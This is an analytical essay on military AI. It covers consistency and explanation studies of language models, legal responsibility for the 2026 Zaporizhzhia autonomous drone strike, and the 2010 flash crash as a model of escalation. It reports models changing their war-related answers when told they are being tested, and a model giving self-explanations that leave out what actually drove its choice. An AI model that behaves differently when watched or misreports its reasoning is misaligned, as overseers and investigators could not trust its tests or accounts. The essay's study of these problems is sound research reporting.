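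The sentence also changed which facts mattered. Because the scores bunched near zero, Chupilkin rescaled them in standard deviations, a measure of their spread. The table shows how much the score changes when a factor goes from low to high. Success and support made war more attractive, and the other three factors made it less attractive.

| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
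| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the probability of success was the strongest factor for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims were the strongest factor for 12. The main change was that the models gave less weight to the reasons for going to war. The weight they gave to civilians rose from 0.81 to 0.88, but that increase is small enough to be chance, and the relative weight of civilians fell in eight models.

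Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. His design cannot rule out the more innocent possibility that a model takes the words "human values" as an instruction to be humane. He did not try other wordings of the sentence, so nobody can tell whether "tested" or "human values" had the larger effect.

If the sentence works as an instruction, an army could leave it in the prompt during operations, but that would help only until somebody removed it or added a competing instruction about winning. On either reading, a score from a test that is announced to the model is weak evidence of how the same model would behave without the announcement. Chupilkin recommends testing with and without such cues, reporting how the answers respond to changes in the facts, and recording which version of the model produced them. Leaving out the announcement may not be enough, because models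 in earlier research he cites could recognise a test from its features.

His experiment concerns starting a war, which is very different from choosing a target, and it reduces a complicated decision to one number. The average of 20.7 therefore does not measure how warlike a deployed system would be. The difference between the two conditions is much better evidence, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

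### Asking the same question again

The simplest way to test consistency is to repeat a question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put thousands of prompts to eight models, repeating each prompt five times per model, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the prompts about crises, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five options, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

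All five answers matched on only 43% of those prompts. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

Giving the same answer five times is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt would match itself in all five runs on only about 44% of them. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. An army could reduce the randomness, which would probably make the answers match more often but would not make them any better. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

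Turning down the randomness would not stop a model's answers from changing with the wording of the prompt either. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the same board-game scenario in four languages, 30 times each. The model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese.

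In a further experiment with the winning side, Touchent added an instruction to write out all the analysis in English. The launch rate rose from 40% to 93%, even though the prompt was already in English. With the same prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. The language made little difference to five of the nine models, because they launched in nearly every condition.

A commander wants advice that changes with the relevant facts. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, and some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real doctrines. But the models' advice also often changes when only the language or the order of the options does, which makes it less dependable. The models also have stable leanings that every copy of a model would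 share, so using many copies would not provide independent opinions or solve the problem of correlated errors that Patriot exposed.

### What counts as an explanation

People who call for explainable weapons can mean different things. Some mean a log of the images and messages a system received, the software version, and what the system recommended or did. A good log provides traceability. It can show that a model received a picture of a truck and labelled the truck hostile, but not why the model chose that label. If a weapon explodes on its target, only fragments of the log may survive.

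Others mean a stated rule, such as the one the governor displayed when it blocked the attack on the funeral. Designers can also put rules in a language model's instructions. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) numbers its rules for a simulated checkpoint so that people can trace an output back to them. Under ROE-10, for example, the system should default to defensive monitoring if someone's intent is ambiguous. But while the governor's rule itself blocks the shot, a language model processes ROE-10 as more text and can cite the rule without having followed it. The framework uses another language model to check the output, which helps only if the checker does not make the same mistakes.

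The remaining kind of explanation is one the model generates when someone asks why it gave an answer. These explanations are fluent and usually sound sensible. However, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model produces them in a separate computation after it has answered, and that this computation could build a plausible story from the answer alone.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) presented GPT-5.2 with a dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. The principle still called for going straight on, but the model swerved, again killing the four men.

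The explanation sounds plausible, and a reviewer who saw only the first case would probably have accepted it. But it left out the sex of the pedestrians, the only thing that changed between the two cases. Each case was presented only once, and the model's answers vary from run to run, so a single reversal could be chance. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance less likely.

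Across 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own behavior removed 11% to 37% of the errors other models made in predicting what it would do next, although 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among the big commercial models.

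These explanations are useful to an engineer who reads thousands of them to learn how a model tends to behave. They are much less useful to an investigator looking into the deaths of one family, who has a single explanation and cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. Touchent's instruction to write out the analysis may have had this effect.

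### Explanation or performance

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both consider explainability important in military AI. Shoker and Dorsey want states to provide verifiable evidence, before deploying these tools, that their use will comply with the law.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks this emphasis is partly misplaced. Soldiers need to know when a system will and won't work. They can learn that by training with it, as they do with animals, without knowing why it behaves as it does. Explanations mostly help the engineers who design a system or repair it after a failure. Wood also worries that users will think a system that explains itself is safer than it is, and will check it less.

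*The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023) makes a related argument, that the debate should count the gains in performance as well as the risks. This argument has considerable merit. If an opaque system wrongly struck one vehicle in a thousand and a fully explainable one wrongly struck one in a hundred, the people in the vehicles would have good reason to prefer the opaque system.

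Those numbers are hard to know. Performance can replace explanation only if it is the same on the battlefield as in the test, and adding a sentence or changing the language greatly changed the results above. Wood's own standard is predictability. A missile that homes in on radar signals can meet that standard without explaining anything, but the language models in these studies mostly do not meet it. Shoker and Dorsey add that testing the model alone leaves out the officers who must work quickly through thousands of its outputs, and that militaries should test the model and the officers together.

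Defenders of opaque systems can also reply that people are not very good at explaining themselves. Wood and Rebera, who want to keep human judgement in the use of such systems, argue that an experienced soldier often sees what a situation requires without applying any rule. If they are right, the reasons the soldier gives afterwards are at least partly a reconstruction. Those reasons can also be sincere but wrong, like the Vincennes crew's memory that the airliner was descending.

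It would therefore be unfair to demand self-knowledge from software that people lack. But courts and inquiries check people's accounts by questioning witnesses separately and comparing their answers with the recorded data, and they can punish anyone who lies. A language model's account of itself needs at least as much checking, and the threat of punishment does not make the model more honest.

Investigators can test a model in a way they could never test the captain of the Vincennes. They can load the same version with the same inputs, change one fact and run it a thousand times. Chupilkin used this method to measure the weight of civilian victims, and Mayne and colleagues used it to show the influence of the pedestrians' sex. Neither relied on the model's own explanation. If a targeting model flags a truck in nine runs out of ten, but in only one out of ten after investigators remove the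 tarpaulin from the picture, they have learned something about the cause, whatever explanation the model generates.

To do this, they need a complete log and the exact model used. Companies can change their online models without notice, as Chupilkin points out, so an army that only rents one may find after a wrongful strike that the version it used no longer exists.

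## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of 2026: who is responsible

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit the wall of a building next door and exploded, killing three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that nobody had been steering the drone and that it had chosen its final target itself. They had also recovered a drone computer whose data the Russians had not encrypted, so they could examine part of the system. Investigators will rarely have that much evidence after an autonomous weapon explodes.

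### Evidence from the wreckage

The New York Times published the findings in August. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, lists the reasons for thinking the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Investigators also found small commercial computers, made by the American company Nvidia, that could have run image-recognition software on board.

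A drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route rather than choosing its own target, as *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out. The unencrypted data is stronger evidence that it chose its own target. The data included pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that, according to the experts, showed which types of object the system had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

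On this account, operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, where it was meant to find a propane tank and dive at it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. The reported failure was therefore in navigation. Nothing suggests that the drone mistook a house or a person for a propane tank, the way Patriot's computer mistook aircraft for missiles.

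All of this comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, but the newspaper's article did not include a picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza says the unencrypted computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider mentions computers from other Russian drones. The conclusion about the fatal drone may therefore depend partly on the assumption that it was the same kind as the others. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, which supports the account of the hardware but not of the software.

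The timing makes the Ukrainian account more credible. According to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister warned on 1 July about a Russian drone with no control antenna. Two days later he said Russia was using an autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told The New York Times that, if the findings hold, the strike would be the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians.

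### What can be traced

Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike could read the types of target in the software, but they did not have the name of anyone who had launched the drone. After Flight 655 was shot down, by contrast, investigators knew who had turned the firing key and had to work out what he had believed.

| Question | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Where did people send the drone? | Officials and experts identify a particular gas station | Who chose it, and why |
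| What was it looking for? | The code covers certain types of object, including propane tanks | Why it picked one object over another |
| Did a person approve the final dive? | The drones had no antennas and sent no radio signals | Whether anything would have made the drone break off |
| Did the people who launched it expect deaths? | Only the circumstances of the attack | Their orders, their test results and what they knew about who was there |

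IRTAFax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*, published the same day, quotes the regional governor as saying that Russian forces had been attacking gas stations in the city since the morning. The governor first reported three people hurt and later five, including an 11-year-old boy wounded at a station. Anyone in the Russian command who was following the news could have known before evening that these attacks were injuring civilians. In a separate attack, a drone hit another gas station in the city, killing one person and injuring at least three, according to UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026).

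Russia has also hit gas stations outside Zaporizhzhia. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian strike on Ukrnafta petrol station in Dnipropetrovsk region kills two adults* (2026) reports that Russia destroyed 37 gas stations belonging to Naftogaz, Ukraine's state energy group, in the first seven months of 2026. That figure, which covers every kind of weapon, makes it hard to believe that the drone was sent to a gas station by accident, but it doesn't show what a particular launch crew knew.

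### A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have killed people this way before Russia did. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* recounts that ten drones flew three to five kilometres and then searched part of the front in "Terminator" mode, attacking whatever their recognition software picked out. The operators had no video and could not intervene. A Ukrainian unit later sent piloted drones, which found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

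The evidence for this is thinner than for Zaporizhzhia. There is no video of the attack, and Kokhanovskyy was not present, according to Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially does not field such weapons. Kokhanovskyy said a defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had prevented wider use, and that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax it. A drone maker therefore has a commercial reason to publicise a success.

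Enemy soldiers and their trucks are lawful targets, which puts the Bakhmut test in a better legal position. But Kokhanovskyy said everything the drones found in the area would be dead. The law protects wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting, soldiers trying to surrender, medics and civilians. The attack was lawful only if the software could recognise such people or the unit had good grounds for believing none were there. The piloted drones that arrived later could show how many people were dead, but not whether any of them had been trying to surrender.

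Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Ukrainian investigators were able to examine the Russian system because some drones failed to explode and their data was not encrypted, but other armies may encrypt theirs.

### The gas station as a target

A deliberate attack on a civilian object is unlawful whether a pilot, a preset route or image-recognition software steers the weapon. An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An ordinary gas station selling fuel to the public does not meet that test, but it might if army trucks regularly refuelled there. Russia could argue that this one supplied Ukrainian forces, though nothing in the Ukrainian account supports this. Even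 then, the attackers would have had to consider the staff and customers and do what was feasible to spare them.

If the station was a civilian object, better software would not have made the attack lawful. A drone that flew round the building and hit a propane tank would have carried out the same unlawful order more effectively, and might have killed more people.

### The operator

The person who entered the destination or launched the drone is the obvious first suspect. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted these words as requiring virtual certainty, so knowing of a risk is not enough.

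Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. This would be a serious obstacle to convicting an operator of murder at the ICC. But the Rome Statute also makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. For that charge, a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator meant to attack the gas station and knew the facts that made it civilian, but not that the operator meant to kill anyone. The judges could still take the deaths into account in sentencing. According to the Ukrainian account, the operators also chose more than a category, because they sent the drone to a particular station.

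IRTAFax reported that Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case on the day of the strike for breaking the laws of war and for intentional killing. Ukrainian law defines intent more broadly than the Rome Statute does, covering people who foresaw a death and knowingly accepted it, even if they did not want it. Someone who sent an armed drone to a working gas station would have trouble claiming they did not foresee that people might die.

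An operator might say he was following orders. The Rome Statute allows that defence only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to attack the gas station because it sold petrol would probably be manifestly unlawful. The operator would have a much stronger defence if his officers had told him that a tank unit refuelled there and he believed them.

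A court would first need a suspect. Arkin's responsibility advisor, a program that makes operators type their names before a mission, would have recorded a name, but the Russian army would hold the record, and Ukrainian prosecutors could not easily get it.

### The commander

A commander who orders a war crime is criminally responsible for it, but the prosecutor has to prove intent and knowledge, just as for the operator. The ICC took this approach in 2024, when it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. The allegations are that they directed attacks at civilian objects and that, where a power plant might have been a military target, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. Neither allegation depends on how the missiles found their targets, so prosecutors could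 bring a similar case over gas stations if they could connect the strikes to an order.

Under Article 28, commanders who gave no such order are still liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them prosecuted. "Should have known" is easier to prove than the knowledge that Article 30 requires.

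The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues both for and against applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons. It says the rule presupposes control over human subordinates and fails when a machine acts independently, but later recommends it as a key remedy against commanders who deploy weapons with foreseeable, serious defects.

The wording of Article 28 supports the first argument, because it concerns crimes committed by forces, and a drone cannot commit a crime. Its launch crew can, though, and if they unlawfully attacked a gas station, their commander could be liable for failing to stop them, whatever kind of drone they used. But if the crew had honestly aimed at an army fuel depot and the drone had strayed, they would have committed no crime, so the commander would not be liable under Article 28, however careless he had been in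 accepting the weapon.

Commanders may also know more than operators about how often a weapon fails. Imagine a drone that hits the wrong building on one flight in ten. An operator who launches one is aware of a 10% risk. For a group of six, if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one such accident is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

and for 60 drones it is more than 99.8%. What is only a risk to the operator is close to a certainty for the officer running the campaign.

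That knowledge cannot be a crime in itself, since anyone in charge of a large bombing campaign knows that some bombs will miss and kill civilians. The law permits this if the attack respects distinction, precautions and proportionality. But a commander who had seen the failure rate could hardly claim to be surprised by civilian deaths, and ought to count the expected deaths when judging proportionality.

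### The programmer and the companies

Under the Rome Statute, a programmer who provides the means for a war crime is liable if they did so to help commit it. Another provision covers people who knowingly contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Writing software that recognises propane tanks doesn't prove either that purpose or that knowledge, because armies store fuel in tanks too. A programmer who had trained the software on pictures of Ukrainian gas stations, knowing where the army would use it, would face a much greater risk of liability.

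The drone's software may therefore be useful evidence of the decisions people made. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to The New York Times as a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Somebody chose those objects, and a developer's files might show why.

An unrelated Russian project illustrates what such files can contain. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a group of freelancers who used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help develop software for an autonomous drone swarm. According to Anthropic, the software could select targets, including a class called "person", and order a detonation without human involvement. The group had trained it on battlefield footage to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy". Attacking a person can be lawful if that person is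 a soldier, but a system with only those two categories cannot classify anyone as a civilian. Such records would give a prosecutor good evidence of what the programmers had left out.

If the drone hit the wall because a programmer made an honest mistake and tested its steering too little, the programmer was negligent, but negligence of this kind is not a war crime under the Rome Statute.

The ICC can try only individuals, so it could prosecute a company's directors but not the company. The law would also have to distinguish the firm that built the targeting system from Nvidia, which sells the same computer to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it does not sell the product in Russia and cannot track every resold unit. Supplying a general-purpose part in this way falls far short of intending to help with a war crime.

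Nvidia might still face questions about negligence or export controls if its products keep turning up in Russian weapons. In August 2026, according to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same computer in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings dated it to March 2025, after Western countries had introduced broad export restrictions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies that build autonomous weapons to be liable for them, and objects that the Geneva draft's accountability clauses give them no responsibility. His argument is strongest for developers who know what their system is for.

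### The state

A state can be held responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even if they exceed their orders. A responsible state must make reparation, which can include compensation.

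According to the Lieber Institute article, a machine's unpredictable actions are hard to attribute to a state when nobody specifically directed them. This seems overstated for weapons that soldiers launch. The launch is the state's conduct, just as it is with an artillery shell, whose landing does not have to be attributed to the state separately. If Russian forces sent the drone to attack a civilian gas station, Russia broke the law of armed conflict, even though the drone made the final choice of tank.

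A breach can be harder to show when the target is lawful and a weapon goes astray. The duty to take precautions requires only what is feasible, so a state can reply that its forces tested the weapon properly and had no reason to expect the error. Civilians may then have been killed even though no one, including the state, broke a rule.

Enforcement is the larger problem for the families in Zaporizhzhia. The Lieber Institute article notes that state immunity often blocks claims in national courts and that victims may be unable to get classified details of how a weapon works. Ukraine already has some of those details, but immunity still protects Russia. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage, where Ukrainians can, without naming the soldier responsible, record claims for relatives killed in unlawful Russian attacks. The register does not itself pay compensation.

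### The responsibility gap

The German philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing how it will behave. A manufacturer is responsible for building a machine badly, and an operator is responsible for ignoring the manual. But a machine that changes its behaviour through experience may do things that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

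Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked whom we could blame. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns and decides for itself, the less its actions reflect their code, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. He also thought it unfair to blame the commander, who ordered the aircraft's deployment but did not control its choice. Blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can punish it.

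Sparrow added a moral premise, that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. On this view, using a weapon is wrong if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Arkin's claim that robots could behave better than people therefore does not refute Sparrow's argument.

These arguments do not fit the Zaporizhzhia drone well. According to Kushnikov, its developers had trained it beforehand for a fixed task, and nothing suggests that it kept learning in flight. It also did roughly what people sent it to do, and hitting a wall is an ordinary way for a drone to fail. Sparrow's aircraft disregards a surrender for reasons of its own, whereas this drone was searching for propane tanks at the place its operators had chosen. A commander who sends a weapon to a gas station cannot fairly claim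 that its attack there was outside his control.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that the law treats each attack as the result of a single decision, while a swarm's choices arise from many machines interacting. This may become a difficulty, but it hardly applies to this strike. None of the drones in the group was transmitting, so they were apparently not sharing targets by radio, and each was carrying out its own instructions.

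### Schmitt: those who deploy the weapon answer for it

In a 2013 article replying to critics of autonomous weapons, Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of armed conflict, argued that a human can still be responsible for an engagement that a machine controls. People decide how to program the weapon and when to use it. If they program it to do something that amounts to a war crime, they are accountable, and so is a superior who knew or should have known and did nothing. People who launch the weapon must also take the precautions that the law requires before any attack.

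Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that blaming people becomes questionable once a drone is flying behind enemy lines without pilot input and nobody can verify what it detected. Only the decisions made before launch can then be judged, but those can be enough to hold someone responsible. A person who sets a time bomb in a market cannot control who walks past when it explodes, and nobody considers that an excuse. For the Zaporizhzhia strike, Schmitt's argument is stronger, provided the gas station was a civilian object and the people who chose it as the target knew that.

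Schmitt's view is less complete when everyone's intentions were lawful. "Answering for" a weapon can mean having to explain its use, losing a command, paying compensation or going to prison. If a commander uses a poorly tested drone against a real fuel depot and it kills a family on a nearby farm, he may deserve to have to explain its use and to lose his command. Whether he can be convicted of a war crime depends on what he intended and knew, and Schmitt's principle doesn't change that. Sparrow's complaint about fairness also has some force if the commander had good test results and no reason to doubt them.

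### Crootof: payment without individual fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, accepts that an autonomous weapon might do something that looks like a war crime without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. In a 2016 article she proposed dealing with such cases through "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, whereas a crime is punished by the state. Under her proposal, a state would be liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by its autonomous weapons, whether or not any individual was at fault. She compared this to how courts and legislatures developed modern tort law in response to industrial accidents in the nineteenth century.

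In a second article in 2022, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. Under a regime limited to autonomous weapons, the families in Zaporizhzhia would have to prove that the drone had been autonomous, and Russia could avoid paying by claiming that somebody had been flying it. Under the broader version, they would have to prove only that a Russian weapon had killed their relatives.

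Under the proposal, families would not have to wait for a criminal conviction to be compensated, and a state that paid for every civilian death would have a financial reason to test its weapons well. The United States compensated the families of the Flight 655 victims without punishing anyone, although that settlement took eight years and did not result from a rule.

Critics can object that a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of doing business. A payment also does not condemn anyone, and a family may want a court to say that a particular person did wrong. Crootof intended war torts to work alongside criminal law, which meets this objection when there is a guilty person to convict. However, nothing in the proposal would make Russia pay, and states that expect to fight wars have little reason to accept this liability in advance.

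### Where the gap remains

The Zaporizhzhia families would face most of the same obstacles to justice if a pilot had flown the drone. Ukraine would still have to identify the pilot, arrest him and find out who gave the order. Existing law covers a deliberate attack on a gas station well enough, and it would be a mistake to treat the case as harder than it is because the drone was autonomous.

The gap does exist for recklessness. In the army fuel depot example, the commander might have seen tests in which the drone often confused military fuel tanks with propane tanks beside houses, then launched it anyway and killed a family. Article 30 would probably protect him, because he did not mean to attack a house and was not virtually certain that it would happen. Under many national legal systems, the same conduct with a car would be manslaughter.

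States could close much of this gap without a new theory of responsibility, by making the reckless use of a weapon a crime in their own military law. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a precedent when it convicted a Bosnian Serb general, Stanislav Galić, over the siege of Sarajevo, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The gap already exists for artillery and bombs, but it matters more for autonomous weapons, because the person launching them relies more on test results and less on seeing the target.

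Some deaths would remain in which the testing was thorough, the target was lawful and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error. Sparrow would rule the weapons out because of these cases. But soldiers already use weapons that occasionally fail without anyone being to blame, and punishing a careful person for such a failure would be unjust. Crootof's answer suits these cases better, because the family is compensated and nobody is made a scapegoat. It becomes a poor answer if armies start calling every error unforeseeable.

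Courts can tell a careful commander from a reckless one only if the evidence survives. Even if the drone's log is lost, the unit that launches it can keep a record on the ground showing who chose the destination, which types of target the software would attack, which version of it the drone was running and how that version had performed in tests.

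## The 2010 flash crash: automated systems reacting to one another

Critics of autonomous weapons also worry about how automated systems will react to one another, and their usual example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index of large companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes.

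### Thirteen minutes of selling

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled the markets all day. Buyers were becoming scarce for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, waiting buy orders had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

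At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its selling program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", and finished in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

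Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold much for long. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though long-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier contracts.

Then the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone would have required about 2,400 more sales over the next minute, twelve times the number of contracts the traders had added. The price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

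At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this happens automatically when a chain of orders would otherwise push the price outside a preset range. During the pause, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. Buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by letting buy orders build up.

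Some individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had automatic pauses, after which staff had to decide whether to resume, and a significant number of firms withdrew. Because these firms stopped separately, rather than all at once as in the E-mini pause, those still trading had fewer buyers. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges and a regulatory body later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

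### The dispute over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied disrupting the market. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said its sale made up only 1% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. But the day's total is a poor comparison, because the sale took 20 minutes and aimed for 9% of the volume during that time. CME Group (2015), which owns the exchange, said that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the regulators' own report, in which they traced the fall to a large sale in that market.

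In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash through spoofing (misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel). He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May, and those orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the market. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

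His guilt does not establish what caused the crash. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini market and found that sell orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They thought he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

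They were less sure that the five-second pause had caused the recovery. Reports of some share trades had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began marking those reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough by itself. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, suggest another contributing cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets aligned.

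Kirilenko and colleagues' most relevant finding for weapons is that the high-frequency traders did not significantly change their trading pattern as prices fell. They had traded in roughly the same way on the previous three days without causing a crash.

The crash was also hard to explain afterwards, even with records accurate to a thousandth of a second. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts did not have the specifications of the trading programs and could not rerun the day's trading. Investigators of a clash between two armies' autonomous weapons would probably have less evidence, since each side would keep its own logs secret.

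### A model of two systems

Suppose two automated systems face each other, and each answers the other's last action with $k$ times its force. If the first action has force $F_0$, the force after $n$ exchanges is

$$F_n = k^n F_0$$

where an exchange means one reply. At $k = 1.2$, each reply is only 20% stronger than the action before it, but twenty exchanges multiply the first action by $1.2^{20}$, or about 38. At two seconds an exchange, this takes 40 seconds. At $k = 0.9$, the twentieth reply has about 12% of the force of the first action, and the exchange dies away. Even then the damage adds up, because the total force used approaches ten times that of the first action.

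Two automated systems can escalate out of control even if each follows its orders exactly. Suppose two opposing commanders each order their system to send six drones for every five the enemy sends. Each commander might consider this a modest way to keep the upper hand, but each response would be 20% larger than the attack before it. An order to reply with equal force would have the same result if each system's sensors overestimated every attack by 20%.

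If the two systems have different values of $k$, the exchange grows when the product of those values is more than 1. With values of 1.5 and 0.8, the product is 1.2, so the exchange grows even though one system always replies with less force than it received. Restraint by one side can be enough to prevent this. If the opponent's value is 1.2, the exchange dies away as long as the other system's value stays below about 0.83. But before the fighting starts, a commander can measure only his own system's value, not the enemy's.

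The flash crash fits this model only loosely, because the fund's program responded to trading volume and the high-frequency traders managed their own holdings. But each program's trades changed the conditions the others responded to.

### The argument for a flash war

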